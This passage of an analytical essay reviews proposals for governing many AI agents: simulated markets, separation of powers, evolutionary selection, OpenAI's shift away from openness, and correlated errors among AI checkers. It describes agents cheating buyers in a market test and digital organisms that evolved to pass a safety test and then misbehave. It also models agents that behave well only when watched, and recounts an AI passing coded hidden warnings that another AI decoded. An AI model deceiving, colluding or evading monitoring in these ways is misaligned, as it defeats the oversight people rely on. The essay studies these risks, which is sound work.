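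Letting buyers recognise sellers they had met before had inconsistent effects. When sellers had no particular instructions, buyers earned $184 in total with recognition and $103 without it. When sellers were told to maximise their own profit, buyers earned $55 with recognition and $160 without it. Buyers would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. Each buyer knew only its own history with a seller, though, so a shared public record might work better. The liability rule was also unusually strong, because sellers could not break it. A real court would sometimes miss the fraud or blame the wrong seller.

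In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a market for second-hand goods with public ratings and a way to report other users. They let 100 agents trade for 30 simulated days, then copied the market and put a different model in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. They tested five models this way, each in three such markets, under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure and instructions to exploit other traders.

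All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers even under ordinary instructions, and did so more often under deadlines. The platform allowed this because it didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. That fault would be easy to fix, and automatic contracts handle such problems well. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the sellers had orders to exploit people, the share rose to 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4.

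Exploitation also raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of things the agents had never owned. On those averages, a $20 deposit would cancel the extra $13 only if overseers caught and punished at least 65% of the cheating agents each week. The test lasted only seven days, and ratings might have hurt the cheating agents more over a longer period.

### A separation of powers for agents

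In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects that an AI agent today can plan a job, carry it out and judge its own result. He proposes a separation of powers like that in a state. A legislative branch sets the limits of each job, and an executive branch does the work in a secure computing environment. A judicial branch checks the result before anyone releases it or takes a step that can't be undone. For the payments agent, one system could set a limit for each supplier, another could prepare the transfer, and a third could compare it with the order before the money leaves. Many offices already bar the person who orders goods from approving the invoice.

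Google DeepMind's proposal partly separates doing work from judging it, since an independent AI judge decides whether an agent has fulfilled its contract. Ruan applies this separation to every job and would enforce it through a blockchain, with deposits that offenders forfeit and taxes on agents that grow too powerful. More than sixty specialised institutions would govern the resulting economy, which seems excessive if the agents are only doing simple tasks such as ordering printer paper.

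Ruan claims that his design reverses adverse selection, because safety becomes part of the system and no longer costs careful agents extra. If everyone in the market has to pay 0.10 for checks, the careless agent also costs 1.10 and loses its price advantage. But a customer can still find an unchecked agent outside the market for 1.00, so the checks help only if banks or suppliers refuse to deal with outside agents, or the law bars them. The DeepMind design has the same weakness. Three branches that run on one model may also miss the same problems.

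The evidence for Ruan's design is thin. It comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the main case study, on settling cross-border payments, describes how the system should work without testing it. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, whose digital token would be used to pay the scheme's deposits and penalties. Allen and colleagues find that decentralised governance of this general kind has no real adoption yet in mainstream AI.

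### What the developer still has to do

In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, every agent must be aligned, resist attacks, run inside its own sandbox and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Its developer is still responsible for all of this, so the market rules replace very little of single-developer control. Erlei and Meub similarly found that telling sellers to care about fairness or combined earnings did far more to stop them leaving big problems untreated than letting buyers recognise individual sellers did.

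The market rules are more useful against harms that no developer can see in its own model. Agents that each behave reasonably can still together cause a crash, or keep prices high without any of them proposing it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch the agents' dealings but can't easily read one system's thoughts. This argument holds for payments and messages, but less well for agents that coordinate without communicating, and each agent's reasoning remains as hard to read as before.

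The plan also needs somebody to run the directory, the gates and the judges. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of these systems and switch off the protections or use them as weapons. Brin's objection to a single ruler would then apply to the market's operator. Splitting the work among several operators would reduce the danger but make an emergency halt harder to coordinate.

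Much of the infrastructure for this proposal doesn't exist yet, but Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment protocol for agents. According to Bansal and colleagues, it uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for payments that agents initiate. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing the rest in small trials, such as letting agents manage a university's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A university could start a trial with little outside approval and could exclude unregistered agents.

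## Evolutionary designs and what selection favours

In the supervised market that Google DeepMind's researchers propose, agents that cheat would lose money and customers. If owners then copied the agents that did well and retired the rest, the population would change over time even if no individual agent changed. Some researchers hope to use this kind of evolution to make AI safer, while others think it is one of the main dangers.

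*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some kinds must spread faster than others (selection). AI agents that pay bills could easily meet all three. Firms give them different instructions, developers base each new version on an old one, and firms keep the agents that save them money. Even a model trained from scratch will resemble its predecessors if developers reuse the earlier data and methods, so inheritance doesn't require exact copying.

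Researchers can run evolution in a laboratory to produce better attacks and defences, where they decide what counts as success and keep only the results they want. People can also let deployed systems compete in an open market and hope that the well-behaved ones survive, but then nobody in particular decides what counts as success.

### Breeding attacks and programs

Self-play red-teaming is one way to find a model's weaknesses, but attackers trained only to succeed tend to settle on a few very similar prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from evolutionary computing to keep the attacks varied. The system sorts attacks into a grid by kind of harm, of which there are 14, and by style, such as slang or role play. A slang prompt about violent crime then competes mainly with other slang prompts about violent crime, and several specialised attackers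 train on the results. These attackers covered over a quarter more of the grid than earlier methods did, against targets ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5-Chat.

Another model, Llama Guard 3, scored how harmful the targets' answers were, so the attackers evolved to elicit answers that Llama Guard recognised as harmful. If Llama Guard overlooks some kind of harm, the system will discard the attacks that cause it, and the developer will never learn about them.

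*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project by MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, lets the opponents change too. It is named after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The project uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the warriors, and the system kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. In a battle between two warriors, 2 points are spread evenly over time and shared by the warriors still running. A warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points, and the opponent gets 0.5.

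The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of these programs, but on average each one beat or tied with only 27.9%, because it had evolved to beat a single opponent.

In the main experiment, each new warrior had to beat the earlier champions from its own run. Over many rounds, the champions did better against human-written programs they had not faced before, and one champion beat about 80% of them. When a warrior had to beat only the latest champion, the runs often produced cycles in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Evolving against a longer history of champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. This gives developers a good reason to keep old attacks in the test suite, since a defence tuned to the newest attack may fail against one that an earlier version resisted.

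Separate runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, although their code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak and appeared only across many runs. It is still a concern for designs that rely on variety, because checkers from different companies might come to behave alike under the same pressures.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

The Core War specialists did well on the score used to select them, but that score measured too little. In the 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures that were supposed to move quickly. Some grew tall and fell over, because the score counted falling as movement.

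A case from Avida, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and evolve, is more worrying. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop these digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds later rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's unchanging inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. When Ofria varied the inputs, some organisms evolved to use their faster methods only part of the time, which gave them a chance of passing. He solved the problem by monitoring them in the main environment.

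Selection alone produced behaviour that looked like cheating on a safety test in Avida, whose organisms were far too simple to plan it. Systems trained by other methods also exploit the way they are scored. Hendrycks describes an agent that was trained to play a boat-racing game but circled the same three targets for points, crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race.

### How quickly a careless agent spreads

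Once agents are in use, the score is whatever leads people to copy them. Suppose that 1% of payments agents skip a safety check, and that being cheaper lets these careless agents spread 5% faster per generation than careful ones. If *x* is the careless share and *s* is the advantage, the share in the next generation is

*x*′ = *x*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sx*)

This is called the replicator rule. It multiplies the ratio of careless to careful agents by 1.05 each generation. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so careless agents make up half the population when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives

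*n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

After 47 of the 94 generations, only about 9% of agents are careless, so people may not see much of a problem. The 94 generations take almost eight years if owners replace their agents monthly, but about four days if agents are copied and modified every hour.

A penalty has to reverse the sign of *s*. Say that overseers switch off every careless agent they catch before anyone copies it. What happens then depends on how many they catch:

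| Careless agents caught per generation | Growth compared with careful agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5% | From 1% to half in 94 generations |
| 4% | +0.8% | From 1% to half in 577 generations |
| 5% | −0.25% | From half to 1% in 1,836 generations |
| 10% | −5.5% | From half to 1% in 81 generations |

Catching 4% of careless agents only delays the result, while catching 5% reverses it. But if overseers catch 10% of careless agents and wrongly switch off 6% of careful ones, the careless share grows again.

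Even a strong penalty won't remove careless agents for good if owners keep making new ones. If one careful agent in a thousand drops its check each generation, and overseers catch 10% of careless agents, the careless share settles at about 1.8%, so the overseers have to keep working.

The penalty also selects for agents that are hard to catch. Suppose some careless agents run the check only when someone seems to be watching, and overseers catch 2% of them. These agents still spread 2.9% faster than careful agents, and grow from 1% to half of the population in about 161 generations. The overseers would see obvious carelessness disappear and might think their rules were working.

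### An ecosystem that runs on shared beliefs

Agents might also behave well because they understand one another. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of people and machines that learn together. The design relies much more on cooperation than on competition. The proposal comes mainly from VERSES, a company that develops AI of this kind.

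In its theory, *active inference*, an intelligent agent maintains a statistical model of what causes its observations. The agent updates the model with each new observation, and acts both to reduce its uncertainty and to bring about the outcomes it prefers. A good model explains the observations accurately without being more complicated than necessary.

Friston and colleagues illustrate the value of sharing with an elephant in a dark room. One person could identify it by feeling around for a tail, several legs and a trunk. Six people could identify it much faster by calling out what they felt, as long as they all knew what a trunk was. AI agents would also need a common language, and the paper proposes that they send each other their beliefs with a measure of their certainty. People could then examine an agent's beliefs directly, which is difficult with current models.

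Friston and colleagues say less about agents that lie. In the simplest version, each agent listens to the messages it expects to learn most from, and a false but surprising message might seem very informative. The theory also allows agents to prefer outcomes that are bad for others, so two agents can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about who should get the money. Friston and colleagues warn about networks that lose their diversity of views or start to resemble predators and prey. They say regulation and social norms are also needed to address the dangers of biased AI.

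This is an ecosystem design, but it has no obvious mechanism to make honest agents spread faster than dishonest ones. The paper's roadmap labels the theory of shared intelligence "established" but a working demonstration "aspirational", and allots eight years to that stage.

### Hendrycks on selfish AIs

Hendrycks expects selection among deployed AIs to favour selfish ones. By "selfish" he means that an AI behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His argument has two main premises:

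1. Competition between companies and between countries will be strong enough to decide which AI systems spread, whatever their designers wanted.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that sometimes make it produce altruism won't protect people from AIs.

To support the first premise, he points out that competition has already led developers to give up safety properties. Older chess programs followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while modern systems learn for themselves and are much harder to understand.

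For the second, he compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The latter can do everything the former can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Similarly, a system entangled in a company's daily work is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off.

People cooperate partly because they expect favours in return, care about their reputations, or want to help their relatives. Hendrycks thinks these mechanisms could make AIs cooperate with one another and leave humans out, because very capable AIs would gain little from human help and would be much more like each other than like us. He also doubts that intelligence will make AIs kind. That would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on these truths is good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of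 being true, the chance of all three would be only about 51%.

The paper's evidence comes mostly from biology and business, and it doesn't measure selection in a real population of AI agents. But the agents in BazaarBench, a simulated second-hand market, earned $33 a week when instructed to exploit others and $20 under ordinary instructions. If owners copied agents in proportion to these earnings, the exploitative ones would grow from 1% to half of the population in just over nine generations. However, that market hardly punished anyone, and a good platform would punish agents that exploit others.

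One of several remedies Hendrycks proposes, an "AI Leviathan", is close to a competitive design. Many AIs would band together, with human help, to stop any AI that tried to seize power. He borrows the idea from human groups that resist bullies together. The arrangement works only while no single AI is stronger than the rest combined, and a coalition able to restrain any AI could also turn against people. He still thinks a group of AIs with different goals could plausibly be less dangerous than one very powerful AI.

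### Useful to whom?

One reply to Hendrycks is that people do the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals evolved to be selfish because natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, whereas people select AI for usefulness. This should make AI submissive and eager to please, even sycophantic, but not interested in domination.

That seems a fair description of today's chatbots. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI to spread, but says that appearing useful helps too. He also expects sycophancy. The two views differ most over what happens when an AI can deceive its users without being caught, the way Ofria's organisms got past his tests. Even sycophancy is a problem for a competitive design, because a checker that tends to flatter the head of accounts may not report his mistakes.

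An agent that is useful to its owner may harm everyone else. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is to blame. He focuses on processes, such as wars and economies, that carry on in much the same way whichever agents do the work. In one story, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

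A critic asked at what point in this story a company whose AI served its shareholders would use its resources against them. The harm could come from side effects. Suppose ten factories each have an obedient AI manager. Dumping waste in the river saves a factory 10 and causes 20 in damage, split equally among the ten owners. If one manager dumps waste, its owner gains 10 and loses 2. If all ten do, each owner gains 10 and loses 20, and replacing a manager with an even more obedient one doesn't help.

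But a manager that understood its owner's interests would suggest that she campaign for a ban on dumping, so the critic's question is harder to dismiss than it first seems. Obedient AIs are much less likely to ruin their owners if the owners can still get rules passed and enforced.

### Whether people would keep the power to choose

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this power without any AI trying to take it. People influence the economy and the state partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

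Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI takes over most work, much of that money could go elsewhere, and people would have less to spend on the products and companies they prefer. A company that insisted on close human oversight would be at a disadvantage to one that let AI decide. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

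People might notice and try to stop this, but each attempt depends on another part of society that is under the same pressure. Voters could protect jobs by law, for example, unless companies had already used their AI profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed many workers, people would keep much of their influence.

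Even wealthy people may not control selection if they let software choose for them. In Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents had instructions to find good value but usually took the first offer. Selection in such a market would favour speed over care, although no customer wanted that.

People have steered selection successfully before. Hendrycks describes how users left Internet Explorer for better browsers after it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. But those users could see many of its faults and suffered from them directly. A payments agent that skips a check may work perfectly for months, and when it fails, someone else may lose the money.

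The developers of AI systems still have much control because they decide what to train for and which models to release. Governments can also set penalties, but these have to cover enough of the market. Suppose that unsupervised careless agents spread 5% faster than careful ones, that overseers catch 10% of careless agents wherever they have authority and none elsewhere, and that every agent does the same proportion of its work under supervision. To stop careless agents from spreading, the overseers would need authority over about 48% of all the work. In practice, the owners of careless agents would move them to the unsupervised part of the market, where they would keep their 5% advantage.

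## OpenAI's founding plan to spread AI widely, and what became of it

OpenAI keeps the weights of its strongest models private, but it began with a plan to make AI safer by giving it to as many people as possible. (A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.) The founders hoped that many AI systems of similar strength would restrain the few that did harm. Brin wants something similar, but OpenAI's founders also planned to build the systems.

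### Many AIs against Dr. Evil

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed safest to him. Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which comes largely from Musk's later lawsuit.

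OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quotes the journalist Steven Levy's interview with Musk and Altman. Musk said of the choice between many AIs and a small number, "We think probably many is good." Levy asked whether this would empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that society keeps its villains in check because most people are good, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors." He was more afraid of one AI far stronger than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

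OpenAI's launch post said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy published the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) has the same wording. The copy OpenAI (2015) now displays leaves out "safely". Alexander quoted the shorter version within a week of the launch, so OpenAI probably removed the word in an early edit, not because it later changed its mind.

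Altman's reply to Levy depends on three assumptions. The first is that most AI will belong to people who use it well, though even then many obedient systems can do harm together, like the ten factory managers who polluted a river. The second is that the good systems will be about as strong as the bad ones, and the third is that they will stop an attack before it does damage. Greg Brockman, another founder, stated the second assumption in March 2016, when he drafted an answer for a WIRED fact-checker. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, though he added that OpenAI didn't claim to have all the answers.

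The plan gave AI systems no reward for exposing one another. It relied on their owners to want protection and to arrange it.

The plan was also less open than the interview suggested, because a few people would decide which AI to share. Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. But in June he had written to Musk about an "ongoing conversation" over what to open-source, and about having five people decide how to use the technology in unclear cases. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

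### A warning from a rival

Alexander attacked the plan six days after the launch. He imagined people in the 1920s who worried that one nation would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invented a bomb that anyone could build from car parts and sent instructions to every household. This prevented a monopoly, but a small mistake in building the bomb would destroy half the planet, and everyone was dead within a week.

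Openness, on this view, lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. Suppose that 1,000 groups each have a powerful AI, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A single group would have to be over 600 times as careless as each of 1,000 groups to be as dangerous as all of them together. But this calculation assumes that nobody can contain the first disaster, and Altman claimed that the other 999 groups could.

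Alexander doubted the plan for two reasons. He expected a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from roughly animal intelligence to far beyond human intelligence in perhaps a month, leaving little time for anyone's AI to respond. He also thought that a very powerful AI might obey nobody, in which case it would hardly matter who owned it. He therefore thought openness was dangerous if AI improved quickly. If it improved slowly, he thought openness was mostly unnecessary, because governments could break up a monopoly as they had threatened to break up Microsoft.

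Progress since 2015 has been closer to the slow case, because language models have improved over years. That makes Altman's plan look better than Alexander expected, but AI could still speed up its own development. Alexander also seems to trust governments too readily, because a government might prefer to share a monopoly's power.

Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, sent the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely accepted the argument in a reply to which Musk answered "Yup." As AI got closer, Sutskever wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI didn't have to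 share the science, though sharing it would help with recruitment for a while.

Three weeks after the launch, then, Sutskever was giving a safety reason for future secrecy and a business reason for present openness.

### How OpenAI became less open

On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons. This is a good standard for judging what OpenAI did later.

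Competition gave OpenAI another reason to stop publishing. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that open research might be helping Google for free. Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and run it on far more computers. This was a serious problem for the founding plan, because publishing a method gives the most power to whoever can use it at the largest scale.

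In the charter it published that April, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. It promised to spread the benefits of AGI and avoid uses that would unduly concentrate power. It also said it had to stay at the cutting edge. But if a careful rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that rival, to avoid a race with no time for precautions. This commitment differed from the founders' plan for many AIs of similar strength, because it would combine two leading projects into one.

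In February 2019 OpenAI withheld a model on these grounds for the first time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, and warned that people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version, then a larger one in May, while sharing the biggest two with selected partners. The delay gave people time to study the risks, but by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model in November.

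Meanwhile, the founders had run short of money. OpenAI (2024) says they realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year in computing, while the non-profit raised only about $135 million in total. They considered a for-profit company, and OpenAI says it refused Musk's demand for absolute control because it would have gone against the mission. In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

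Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons not to open-source its models. It offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets customers' programs use a model on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI gave three main reasons for not open-sourcing its models, and listed income for its research first. It also said that it could respond to misuse through an API but could not adjust access to a model it had given away. Both reasons are sensible. That September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020), which suggests that a company with enough to offer could get more access than an ordinary customer.

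By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Sutskever had given up on openness. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), arguing that it made no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI would be. But when the interviewer asked why OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's details secret, he ranked competition first among the reasons, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), published the next month, he granted that open source keeps power from concentrating among the people who build AI, but thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models. He said current models weren't that capable. His safety argument therefore applied mostly to later models, and competition does more to explain why OpenAI was already keeping its models closed.

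Competition also led OpenAI to return partly to openness. In January 2025, Altman admitted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source (Fortune, 2025). Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, suggested that open weights would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want ChatGPT or the API. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models but kept its strongest models closed.

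When safety and profit favored the same decision, outsiders can't tell which motive drove it. The decision to hold back GPT-2 is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety concern was sincere, because the company had no product to protect at the time. It did, however, announce its first investors only a month later. The return to open weights looks more commercial. Investors were also pressing OpenAI to restructure. The Fletcher School describes a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company without profit caps. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

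### Access for everyone, from one provider

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people. He prefers the second and wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. He now calls the worry over GPT-2 misplaced. But he can imagine times when OpenAI would have to reduce people's freedom to use AI in order to gain "resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand new dangers.

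The Decoder points out that Altman doesn't offer a variety of competing providers as an alternative, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still describe itself as decentralising power.

This matters if many AIs are supposed to check one another. A million customers of one API may have a million agents, but these all share one model's blind spots, and the company can cut any of them off. That makes it easier to stop a criminal, but it also means that none of the agents can restrain the company. With open weights, the company could no longer cut the agents off, though they would still share the same blind spots.

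### Others who want AI in many hands

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that good AIs will be able to stop bad ones, much as police stop criminals. In July 2024, when Meta was releasing the weights of its Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold criminals in check. This is more plausible than a balance among equals, but it offers little protection against the governments and institutions themselves. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

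Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge of them, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. Buterin thinks defence will keep up only if people work at it, whereas the founders of OpenAI assumed it would keep up if everyone had AI.

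The most developed political argument comes from *Gaming the Future*, a book by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. One chapter, Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of countless people and institutions that trade and make requests of one another. The chapter argues that AIs should join them, and that if each AI is a small player among many, it has a reason to uphold the rules that let it benefit from everyone else's work.

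The book's model is the US Constitution, whose framers gave officials limited powers and set institutions against each other. They accepted slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. For AI, the chapter likewise recommends avoiding the worst outcomes and leaving later generations free to improve the system.

However, the chapter starts by assuming that people have already achieved computer security, which is a strong assumption. It also admits that AIs may be much better than humans at faking their motives. In one study it describes, an AI gave investment advice while holding bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. It mentioned clouds on the horizon, which meant nothing to human readers, but a second AI correctly decoded the remark as a warning. Systems that can communicate this way could collude without people noticing, even when people can read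 their messages. The small players also may not stay small when building a leading model costs billions.

### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, who also wrote the paper on singletons, expected openness to do mostly good in the short and medium term because it spreads useful technology sooner. He saw a serious danger as developers get closer to very advanced AI. Rivals who have all the leader's methods will be close behind, so the leader can't slow down for safety without risking its lead. But he also thought openness could make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits. He favoured letting outsiders contribute to safety work and examine a developer's plans, even where sharing everything would be unwise.

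*Gaming the Future* suggests the reply that a long lead, though it gives a careful developer time for safety work, may look to other countries like the start of a permanent takeover. A nuclear power that expects a takeover has a reason to strike first, even if it is wrong about what the AI can do. So a closed project with a large lead might avoid a careless race but provoke a war. Sharing safety methods and letting rivals inspect the project would partly address both dangers, which is a good argument for Bostrom's partial openness. These measures would not reassure a rival that objected to anyone having the lead.

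### Where defence can keep up

Software is the most favourable case for the founders' third assumption, that good AIs can stop bad ones in time. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and an AI tool can find 90 of them. If the program's maker uses the tool first and fixes all 90, an attacker with the same tool will find nothing new. But an attacker with a different tool, which finds 90% of flaws independently of the first, can expect to find 9 of the 10 that remain. The maker is therefore safer when the attacker's tool misses the same flaws, even though such correlated errors make a panel of checkers less useful. A maker that used both tools would leave about one flaw, which may still be enough for an attack.

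Finding and fixing a flaw also isn't enough, because customers have to install the fix. If attackers need two days to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital takes 30 days to update its machines, the hospital is exposed for 28 days. Better AI could cut the attackers' two days to an hour without making it easier for the hospital to take its scanners out of service for the update. Altman wants to use new models rapidly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and to train them to help people write safer code. That should help defenders who update quickly, but may leave slower ones worse off than before.

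Nobody can patch human bodies the way they patch software. Moderna settled on the design of its covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. AI may also speed up trials and manufacturing, but these involve people, factories and waiting to see whether the vaccine works. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubles every five days grows about 4,000-fold in two months. An attacker would therefore have a large advantage over a defender with the same AI.

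Defenders would do better with measures that work against many diseases and are in place before an outbreak, such as air filters, stocks of good masks and routine testing of sewage for new pathogens. Altman likewise calls for countermeasures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. With enough of these measures, wide access to AI might be tolerable even in biology, but spreading AI doesn't put them in place.

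In 2026 the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. This gap is useful for defending against criminals. If a software maker can use a new model six months before criminals can download an equally capable one, it has six months to fix the flaws the model finds. In biology the same six months help much less, unless people use them to build general defences.

The lag makes open models a weaker check on the leading companies. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, an open model a year behind can manage tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's, far short of Brockman's "about the same capabilities". The leading companies also decide who counts as a defender and gets the strongest models early, which is much the kind of power OpenAI's founders wanted to keep out of a few hands.

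## Whether AI systems in fact check one another

OpenAI's founders expected well-behaved AI systems to stop the dangerous ones. Brin's informers, Drexler's critics and the opponents in a debate depend on a smaller version of this idea, that one AI system will notice and act when another does something wrong. Researchers have mostly tested noticing and acting separately, in experiments that weren't about competitive designs. The results on noticing give reason to doubt that buying systems from several companies is enough to get independent checkers. Whether a checker acts seems to depend a good deal on what it stands to gain.

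### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice exam questions. The one run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. They found correlated errors in all three datasets.

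Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. The researchers then estimated how much this agreement rose when the models had something in common.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
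| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Extra agreement if one company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if both are well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

("Well above average" here means one standard deviation, so roughly the top sixth of models.)

A firm that buys its critic from a rival company avoids the small extra agreement in the third row. If it also buys the best model available, it gets the extra agreement in the last row, which on Helm is about six times as large. Company names can also be a poor guide to independence. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although nobody has publicly described a connection between them.

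Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. Two people who have never met will often choose the same wrong option if it is especially tempting, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly can be counted as making the same mistake. The questions also came from exams, and models that share misconceptions about chemistry might not miss the same cases of fraud.

Even so, agreement on wrong answers matters for a critic. Suppose a payments agent misreads which supplier should receive a payment, and a critic checking the same invoice also gets it wrong half the time. If the critic names the same wrong supplier, it confirms the mistake. If it names a different one, the answers conflict and the head of accounts will look at the invoice. If the two agree in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, 30% of the agent's mistakes are confirmed. If they agree in 33% of those cases,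 only about 17% are. So a critic that is often wrong can still be useful if its wrong answers tend to differ from the agent's. That advantage disappears when the critic can answer only "approve" or "reject", because a critic that misjudges a wrong payment then always approves it. Firms would do better to have the critic work out its own answer before it sees the agent's.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

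Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what similarity does to a judge. They started from a standard measure of how far two models' results overlap beyond chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

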